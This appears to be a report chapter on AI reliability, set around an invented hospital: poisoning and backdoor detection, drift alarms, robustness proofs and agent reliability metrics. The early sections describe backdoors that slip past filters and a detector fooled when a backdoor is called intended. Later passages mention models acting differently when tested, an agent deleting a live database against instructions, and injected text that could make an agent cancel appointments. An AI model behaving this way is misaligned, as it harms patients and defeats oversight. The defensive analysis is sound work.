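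Filters designed to catch poisoned data can also fail. The poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer* were short, harmless-looking answers that made the trained model favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues tried four filters, including two set up with inside knowledge of the attack. None caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about the share of clean examples that such filters remove by mistake. The same types of filter had caught every example of a cruder attack. Using another model to reword every answer often weakened the effect but didn't reliably stop it. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, which is an extreme case, and the researchers did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

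**Inspecting the trained model.** A hospital that buys a model usually can't see the training data, but it may be able to have the model itself examined. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years studying how to detect tampering in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights (its parameters), which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other, which works backwards to find the trigger that activates a trojan, was arguably more successful but takes much more computing. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the report treats detection in large language models as an unsolved problem.

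Some newer results are better. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed another model. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, those rates would still produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoor found. The reviewing model flagged only one of the 47 when its instructions described the hidden behaviour as intended, so a dishonest developer might be able to prevent an alarm by describing a backdoor that way. False-alarm rates also may not transfer to new training settings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector flagged two of six clean models when the researchers changed those settings, but none after they rescaled its statistic.

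Testing a model's behaviour is less informative. Hu and colleagues' backdoored 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

**Further training on clean data.** The evidence that this removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor. In the strongest case Hu and colleagues report, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Their backdoors were also stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with clean training leaving about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. They planted a preference between brands rather than a triggered command, which may explain the difference. Neither team tested models close in size to the leading commercial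 ones.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. It is safer to go back to an earlier version or to retrain from scratch without the poisoned data, but retraining requires knowing which data were poisoned. ETSI notes that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording at least the source and the collection date. It also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

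Since each of these defences can fail, Reese and colleagues advise combining several. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's actions before they run, which can work regardless of the trigger. At the invented hospital, the nearest equivalent is the radiologist who reads every X-ray, though perhaps not until the next day.

### Data that arrive after training

A hash taken at training time cannot detect changes to data the system reads later. Suppose the hospital in our example adds an assistant that retrieves each patient's earlier reports and keeps notes on what the radiologists prefer. Anyone who can edit the reports or the notes can change the assistant's answers without modifying the model.

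These stores need the same treatment as training data, with limits on who may write to them, a signed record of each change and a way to undo it. The NSA and its partners ask that new data and user feedback meet the same security standards as training data, and ETSI recommends an audit log of changes to a system's standing instructions. Screening the content is harder. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that, in experiments on agents' long-term memory, strict filters for unnatural text stopped some attacks but also made the agents less useful. A record of who wrote each note would at least let the hospital delete the bad ones and keep the rest.

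### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Inputs also change without tampering. An operator can detect this change, called distribution shift or data drift, by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample from the time of testing. The operator has to choose a test statistic, which summarises the difference as a number, and an alarm level.

In the invented example, the hospital tracks the average brightness of each day's 200 X-rays on a scale from 0 to 255. The 5,000 test X-rays have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 20. The average of 200 X-rays varies much less, with a standard error of 20/√200, or 1.41. In March the new scanner arrives and takes 80 of the 200 daily X-rays. Its images are 10 points brighter on average, which raises the daily average by 4 points, or 2.83 standard errors.

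| Alarm level (distance from 120) | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors (2.8 points) | 22 days | 1.3 days |
| 3 standard errors (4.2 points) | 370 days | 2.3 days |
| 4 standard errors (5.7 points) | 43 years | 8.3 days |

The middle level looks like a good choice, since one extra day of delay gives almost a year without false alarms. But the table is based on the assumption that every day is a random draw from the same patients. In practice, Mondays differ from Sundays, so the hospital should check how much its daily averages varied last year before it sets the level.

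Tracking each machine separately would detect a shift sooner. The new scanner's 80 X-rays have a standard error of 2.24, so a shift of 10 points would set off a three-standard-error alarm on the first day 93% of the time. However, this would require three charts, which together would give a false alarm about every four months.

The alarm is more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a manufacturer's overnight software update, than for a new scanner, which the hospital already knows about. The speed of a change is a poor guide to its cause, although the joint guidance suggests that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. A new scanner or a software update can cause abrupt changes without any attack, and an attacker could work slowly.

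### Changed inputs and worse decisions

A brightness alarm does not show that the software has started to make more mistakes. If *x* stands for an X-ray and *p*(*x*) for how often X-rays like it occur, then

failure rate = Σₓ *p*(*x*) × *P*(wrong | *x*)

An input monitor tracks only *p*(*x*). If the software scores bright and dark images equally well, the new scanner changes *p*(*x*) but not the failure rate. A shift can even improve performance, as with the models that ranked cases better in Hanoi than on their own test data.

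Decisions can also get worse while the inputs look the same. If the radiologists adopt a guideline that counts small collapsed lungs as urgent, the images stay the same but some of the old scores become wrong. The statistic may miss a real change, such as one machine's images becoming brighter while another's become darker. A backdoor trigger on a single X-ray would hardly move the average over 200 X-rays.

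The direct way to detect a change is to count mistakes. The invented hospital can do this because a radiologist reads every X-ray within about a day, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. At 400 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital sees about 33 a month, and the software would miss about one of them at the 3% miss rate from the vendor's test. If the new scanner raises this to five a month, the hospital could set an alarm to go off when it counts four misses in a month. Assuming that misses follow a Poisson process (independent events at a steady average rate), the hospital would get a false alarm about once every four and a half years, but would take about six weeks on average to detect the change. In that time, the software would have put about seven patients with collapsed lungs in the ordinary queue.

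The brightness alarm takes about two days, so it is worth having even though it cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. When it goes off, the hospital can stop using the software for the new scanner and read that machine's X-rays promptly until it has checked enough of them to know whether the change is harmful.

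## Testing and proving that a model's decisions are robust

A drift alarm goes off only after the inputs have changed. Before the new scanner arrives, the hospital in our example wants to know which changes in an X-ray leave the software's decision the same. Researchers can sometimes prove this for very small changes, but they have to test the effect of a new scanner.

### Local robustness

A model is locally robust at an input if its decision stays the same for every other input within a given distance. In symbols, a model *f* is robust at the input *x* within distance *r* if

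*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, which the tester has to choose. One common choice is the largest change in any single pixel. Another is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and no pixel may change by more than two steps, the number of variants of a 224 × 224 pixel image is about 35,000 digits long, far too many to test them all.

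Robustness to every nearby input is a worst-case claim, so a single counterexample refutes it. A tester may instead want to know what proportion of nearby inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose one in a million variants of an urgent X-ray falls below the cut-off. Random noise in the scanner would almost never produce that variant, but an attacker could search for it. The tester can estimate the proportion by random sampling. If 3,000 random variants all get the same decision, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of variants get a different one. To turn such results for individual X-rays into an overall failure rate, the tester also needs to know which X-rays the hospital will receive.

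A robust model can still be wrong. Software that gave every X-ray a score of 0 for collapsed lung would be perfectly robust but miss every case. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved the decision stable.

### Searching for counterexamples

The easiest way to gather evidence of robustness is to try to make the model fail. Random changes rarely find the worst case, so testers use the model's gradients, which show how its score responds to a small change in each pixel. In projected gradient descent, the tester shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, pulls back any pixel that has moved further than *r*, and repeats this from many random starting points.

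A counterexample disproves a claim that a model is robust, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute claims about neural networks. One deliberately simple entry relied on projected gradient descent to find counterexamples. On a set of claims about sentence classifiers, it found all 662 counterexamples that the winning tool found. On another set, whose designers had hidden counterexamples from this kind of search, it found none, while the winner found 45.

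### Carrying bounds through a network

Formal verification replaces the search with a calculation that covers all the inputs in a range at once. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

*h₁* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 0.9)

*s* = *h₁* − *h₂*

The decision is "urgent" if *s* is above 0. For pixel values of 0.6 and 0.3, *s* is 0.3, so the decision is urgent. The claim is that it stays urgent if each pixel changes by up to 0.1. The simplest method works out a lowest and highest value at each step:

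1. *x₁* lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x₂* between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. *x₁* − *x₂* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does *h₁*.
3. *x₁* + *x₂* − 0.9 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative values become 0, so *h₂* lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. *s* is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.2, or −0.1, and at most 0.5.

The lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the decision is robust. But no input produces −0.1, because *x₁* would have to be 0.5 in the first neuron and 0.7 in the second.

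Splitting the problem into two cases removes the contradiction. If *h₂* is 0, then *s* equals *h₁*, which is at least 0.1. If *h₂* is above 0, then *s* is (*x₁* − *x₂*) − (*x₁* + *x₂* − 0.9), which simplifies to 0.9 − 2*x₂*. This is also at least 0.1, because *x₂* is at most 0.4. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the claim. The same reasoning shows that the decision is safe for any change below 0.15. At 0.15, both pixels can equal 0.45, which makes the score 0.

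The best tools do this on a larger scale. They carry formulas as well as numbers through the layers, which avoids much of the double counting. If the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases. Thirty undecided neurons can produce over a billion cases, so a tool may run out of time before it finds an answer.

### What the tools can settle

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims (93.8%), proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. In 2025, it settled 2,575 of 2,699 (95.4%). The share fell because the 2026 competition added eight sets of claims, several of them hard. On the 16 sets used in both years, some with new questions, the share rose to 96.5%.

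A claim counts as settled even if it is refuted, so these percentages do not measure how robust the networks are. They also depend heavily on the kind of network, as the winner's 2026 results show.

| Network | Parameters | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
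| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A tool can therefore check large regions of possible encounters instead of tiny neighbourhoods around single examples. When researchers first checked these claims, some checks took days and some never finished. Three tools can now prove or disprove all 186 claims with a limit of under two minutes per claim.

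Larger networks are not always harder to verify. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 claims about it, though some of those claims allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the winner failed on 77 of 200 claims about them. Transformers contain more complicated operations than the networks these tools were first developed for, and the designers had already removed the easy claims. Large language models are also transformers, but with billions of parameters.

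Training a network so that its robustness can be proved helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.54% of the photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.19% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

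A low certified accuracy may also reflect the limits of the verification tool. A wider version of the 2/255 network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the narrower one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

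The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 returned at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer claims, but the contest could not really check them because its designers had removed most claims with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten incorrect or unsupported results elsewhere. Rounding raises further doubt, because many tools calculate as if computers used exact numbers.

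The runner-up settled 3,108 claims with no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that can be checked separately, so that it matters much less who or what wrote the tool.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works even on models that are too large for formal verification, because it only has to run the network and not analyse its internals. The tester adds random noise to an image, records the model's decision, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common decision as the answer. The robustness guarantee applies to this vote, which is in effect a new classifier, and not to the original model.

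Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *pA* be the probability of the most common decision and *pB* that of the runner-up. The vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

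The formula is derived from the worst case, in which the boundary between the two decisions is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Moving the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. A move of 0.64 is then 1.28 standard deviations, just enough to reduce the leading decision from 90% to 50% and raise the other from 10% to 50%. For any other arrangement of the model's decisions, the same move leaves the leading decision at least as far ahead.

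The tester has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same decision, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that *pA* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius grows only to about 1.9. More noise also increases the radius, but it can hide the edge of a collapsed lung, which may be only a faint line. At σ = 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, a radiologist could not see that line in any single noisy copy, and the model may miss it too. The copies could then agree almost unanimously on the wrong decision.

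### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

An ISO series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. In the introduction to Part 2, ISO distinguishes between using statistics to demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions and proving that it does.

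Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods, but ISO's catalogue lists it as under development. ISO (2025) prepared the draft for comment in December 2025, and voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO's project record.

The series concerns methodology, so a vendor's statement that it followed Part 2 doesn't by itself show that its model is robust. The hospital in the example would still have to ask which distance measure the vendor used, how large the radius was, and for what share of X-rays the proof succeeded.

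### When distance is the wrong measure

A small mathematical distance often has little to do with the changes that matter. Suppose the invented hospital's software uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness rescaled from 0 to 1, and the new scanner makes every pixel brighter by 10 on the original 0-to-255 scale. A radiologist would read the image the same way, but the Euclidean distance between the two images is (10/255) × 224, or about 8.8, nearly 14 times the radius of 0.64.

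Suppose the only sign of a collapsed lung is a faint line 200 pixels long and 10 steps brighter than its surroundings. Erasing it changes the image by (10/255) × √200, or about 0.55. This is within the radius, so the guarantee would require the software to give the same answer with or without the line.

Researchers have tried to define more realistic changes. One set of claims in the 2026 competition concerns movements of a robot's camera. The winner proved 93 of the 100 claims, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools settled all 72 claims, proving 64, but those proofs cover only the slants that the second network can produce. For the sentence classifiers, the designers converted reworded sentences into lists of numbers and drew a box around them. The box may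 leave out other ways of saying the same thing, and it includes points that match no sentence.

### Testing in new places

A new hospital differs from the old one in many ways at once, and nobody has a formula for simulating its X-rays, so testers have to collect real ones. The most important design decision is to hold out whole sites. If a developer pools images from five hospitals and sets aside a random fifth, the test only measures how the model performs at hospitals included in its training data. Training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth, for each hospital in turn, gives five results, each for a hospital the model was not trained on. Similarly, all recordings of one user should be in either the training data or the test data, not both. To test how a driving system performs when it first encounters snow, a developer has to keep snowy days out of its training data.

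The tester should also fix the cut-off in advance. Resetting it with data from the new site shows how the software would perform after local adjustment, which is useful to know but is a different result. Reports should give the errors at the fixed cut-off for each site, because an average AUROC can hide them, as it did for edema at Stanford.

Testing on thousands of images does not make up for testing at only a few hospitals. If the software passes at three randomly chosen hospitals out of three, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would pass is 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. Raising that limit to 95% would take 59 hospitals without a failure.

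The developers trained the traffic sign networks from the competition on German signs and then tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, with results that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. The network that did better on German signs scored 96.45% on those, 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs, so its error rate rose from 3.6% to 11.8% and 18.5%. The foreign tests were easier than real driving because the developers kept only the types of sign that also exist in the German data, 23 of 62 for Belgium and 15 of 58 for China. A car in China would meet the other 43 types as well. These are small networks from 2023, and larger ones may do better, but leaving out those sign types would limit the test for any network.

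Testers can seldom tell the cause of a drop in performance between sites from the drop alone. To find it, they can change one thing and keep the rest the same, for example by filming the same junction in sunshine and in rain. With AI agents, they can reword a request, though agents also need repeated runs. The invented hospital should not X-ray patients twice just for a test, but it could put a dummy chest in both scanners. That would isolate the effect of the scanner, though a dummy cannot represent the variety of real patients.

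### Proofs about the surrounding software

The invented hospital's system also contains ordinary program code, which opens image files, shrinks the images, passes them to the model and sorts the reading list. Engineers can state exactly what this code must do, for example that no file may make it crash. But nobody can define what a collapsed lung looks like in terms of pixels, so most proofs about image models establish only local robustness.

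Proofs about ordinary code used to take experts years, but AI has made them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

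The team converted existing fuzzing tests, which run a program on many inputs to see if any cause a crash, into formal statements that no input up to a set size causes one. Claude then wrote a proof for Rocq, a program that checks each step, so people can trust the proof without reading it if they trust Rocq, the formal statement and the description of the computer. According to a Russian-language news item, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a common type of security hole, in the widely used library libexpat.

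The guarantees are strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists their scope as 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a modelled environment running Linux on a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It can still give a wrong answer. For example, an image library that turned every X-ray upside down would meet the guarantee. For one component, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, OpenNET reports a stronger result, a proof that the code follows the published specification.

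The proofs do not automatically carry over if the invented hospital's computers use a different type of processor, because the compiled code is then different. Even a proof that did apply would give no more reason to trust the model's scores. The hospital could still use proved code to limit some of the damage. For instance, a simple rule could send any X-ray that has no score after ten minutes to the top of the list, and engineers could prove that the program always follows this rule.

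## Measuring the reliability of AI agents

The hypothetical hospital's X-ray software gives the same image the same score every time, and the score affects only the reading order. AI agents are harder to test. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using software tools, such as those for searching the web or editing a database, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Suppose the hospital also installs an agent to book follow-up scans. It reads the radiologist's report, finds a free slot, cancels any appointment that clashes and writes to the patient.

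An agent that books medical scans may book different ones when given the same report twice. The booking system may time out halfway through a booking. If the agent cancels the wrong appointment, another patient may take the slot within minutes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite real cases of this kind, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

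An AI agent's results can vary between runs of the same task, in part because language models normally choose each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences on busy servers can change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different action. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that single-run benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

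### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet calculate an agent's probability of working without failure, because failure has no agreed definition and the mix of requests the agent will receive is unknown. Instead, they measure four properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

| Property | What the twelve metrics cover |
|---|---|
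| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that reflects both |
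| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the least intuitive. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 runs scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16. An agent that succeeds in 5 of 10 scores 0, and one that succeeds in none scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all 10.

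Consistent failure scores highly because people can plan around it. If the booking agent always fails on patients with pacemakers, staff can book those scans themselves, but if it fails on a random 30% of patients, they have to check every booking. The score doesn't measure whether the agent is useful, so it should be read alongside accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because an agent with 16.7% accuracy succeeds too rarely for its results to vary enough to bring its score below 0.44.

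Consistency is also weak evidence that an answer is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behaviour was usually associated with correct answers, but on hard tasks 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran one model three times on 100 tasks. The model passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and varied on only seven.

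### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of each request. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote these in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the team changed data formats, such as how dates appear, or injected seven types of fault, including timeouts and empty replies. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

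Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because luck alone often produces the same result four or five times.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy across the 15 agents. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

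- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a different pattern on 19 tool-calling tasks, where agents kept the order and varied the details.
- **Robustness** to faults was high, at 0.95 or more for 12 of the 15 agents. Scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.
- **Predictability** varied most, from 0.43 to 0.84. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination got worse in some of them on GAIA.
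- **Safety** improved, with fewer violations in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The settings may also have contributed, since the team ran ordinary models at temperature zero but had to leave reasoning models, which include many of the most capable, at their default settings.

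A slow rise in reliability is hard to compare with a fast rise in accuracy, because an agent that solved one easy question every time, failed all the others and stated its confidence correctly would have a reliability score of 1. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability could be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years, though the researchers don't expect it to do so.

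Equal weights also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Two agents on the tracker tie at 0.76, but one scores 0.59 for predictability and 0.93 for robustness, while the other scores 0.74 and 0.85. A hospital that wants the agent to ask for help when unsure should prefer the second. A reviewer on the site PREreview criticised the lack of guidance on choosing weights and asked whether using correlated metrics counts the same strength twice.

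Agents running GAIA could at first open a file containing the answers. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The team fixed both problems before the final version. The team also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of scaffold may matter less for newer models. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared coding agents that used the same model in different scaffolds. Their outcomes agreed on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% for the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

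### Newer models

Nobody has published all twelve metrics for the models released since, but two studies ran some of those models repeatedly on the same tasks. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 16 attempts at each of 84 game-development tasks. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts and had a 39.4% chance of succeeding five times out of five. If each attempt had an independent 51.7% chance of success, the model would have succeeded five times out of five less than 4% of the time, so it mostly succeeds on the same tasks each time. Models with higher accuracy were not always more dependable. GLM-5 succeeded on more single attempts than GPT-5.6 Terra (42.9% to 40.4%) but was less likely to succeed on all five (20.3% to 27.5%). With 84 tasks, each of these figures has a standard error of about four or five points.

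*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, arranged in groups of four similar prompts. Each prompt was a single question, and the models had no tools, so the results apply to the models inside agents rather than to the agents themselves.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 tries at a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
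| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The designers kept only prompts that had caused at least one earlier model to fail, so everyday failure rates should be lower.

Between the two Fable versions, single-try accuracy rose by 7.7 points and success on all 16 tries rose by 24 points. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding, although the two results look like opposites. Success on all 16 tries rises automatically with accuracy, and their metrics try to exclude that effect. Repeated success is the more useful measure for somebody who needs an agent to work every time, and it is improving quickly.

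### Rewordings and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents coped with failing tools but did worse when instructions were reworded. Rewording caused larger drops on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer-service request leads to only a few possible actions, while a misread research question can start the wrong search. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) makes the similar point that an agent can carry a misreading into all its later actions.

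However, some of the rewordings changed the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The team's example rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. GPT-4o may also have dropped necessary details from other questions, and the resulting errors would then be counted against the agent.

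Kelly and colleagues checked their variants by hand and still found that one small change could matter. Among the top 12 models, in most groups of variants with any failure, exactly one prompt caused it. The variants changed names, layouts or pictures, and sometimes the answer, so the result is evidence of sensitivity to small changes in general and only partly of sensitivity to wording.

The good results for broken tools depend on a mild test. The team injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to their published pseudocode, the test software then retried each faulty call up to three times, with a better chance of success each time. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have returned a fault to the agent.

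In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disturbed about 40% of calls, up to a limit per task, and included silent errors such as out-of-date values. Performance fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. GLM-4.7 fell from 89.5% to 68.4% on telecoms tasks, which would be a robustness score of 0.76. Chen and colleagues call their setting intentionally severe, and they tested only open-weight models, most of them well behind the current leaders. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Fable 5 succeeded on every listed run of two tasks that required it to retry after an error. But *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 tended to give up when a tool failed only briefly. Fault robustness is probably close to solved for a simple retry, but not for long outages or plausible wrong data.

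None of the twelve metrics covers deliberate attacks. An average over five rewordings is a poor guide to how an agent handles the worst one, which an attacker would look for. The mathematical proofs available for small image classifiers don't extend to agents. The hospital would have to test separately whether text hidden in a referral letter could make its agent cancel appointments.

### When a person should take over

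An agent doesn't have to be right every time if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate; for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration error, a tester groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

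An agent's stated confidence can then determine whether the agent or a person does the task. Suppose the agent has confidence *c* that its action is right, a wrong action costs *L*, and having a person do the task costs *H*. The person should take over when the expected loss from letting the agent act, (1 − *c*)*L*, is greater than *H*, which happens when *c* is below 1 − *H*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) also treats handover as a decision that weighs confidence against explicit costs.

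Suppose a wrong booking costs the invented hospital £60 and a booking by staff costs £6. Staff should then take every request on which the agent's confidence is below 90%. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and of 1,000 requests it reports 97% confidence on 600, 80% on 250 and 50% on 150.

| Who books | Wrong bookings | Booked by staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books everything | 143 | 0 | £8,580 |
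| Staff book everything | 0 | 1,000 | £6,000 |
| Staff book requests below 90% | 18 | 400 | £3,480 |
| The same rule, but the agent states 97% for the middle group too | 68 | 150 | £4,980 |

The rule needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that the agent must state higher confidence on the requests it will get right. If the agent stated 86% for every request, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, since it gets 857 of the 1,000 right, but staff would book everything. In the table, we optimistically assume that staff make no mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people working without aids got 90.8% of the easy starting prompts right.

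Real agents fall well short of this example. On τ-bench, the benchmark closest to a booking desk, Rabanser and colleagues found every agent severely overconfident. For most of them, confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' confidence can help to rank cases but needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a probability. The hospital could recalibrate by recording the outcomes of a few hundred requests and replacing each stated confidence level with the success rate observed at that level. This would correct the figures but couldn't improve how well they rank cases.

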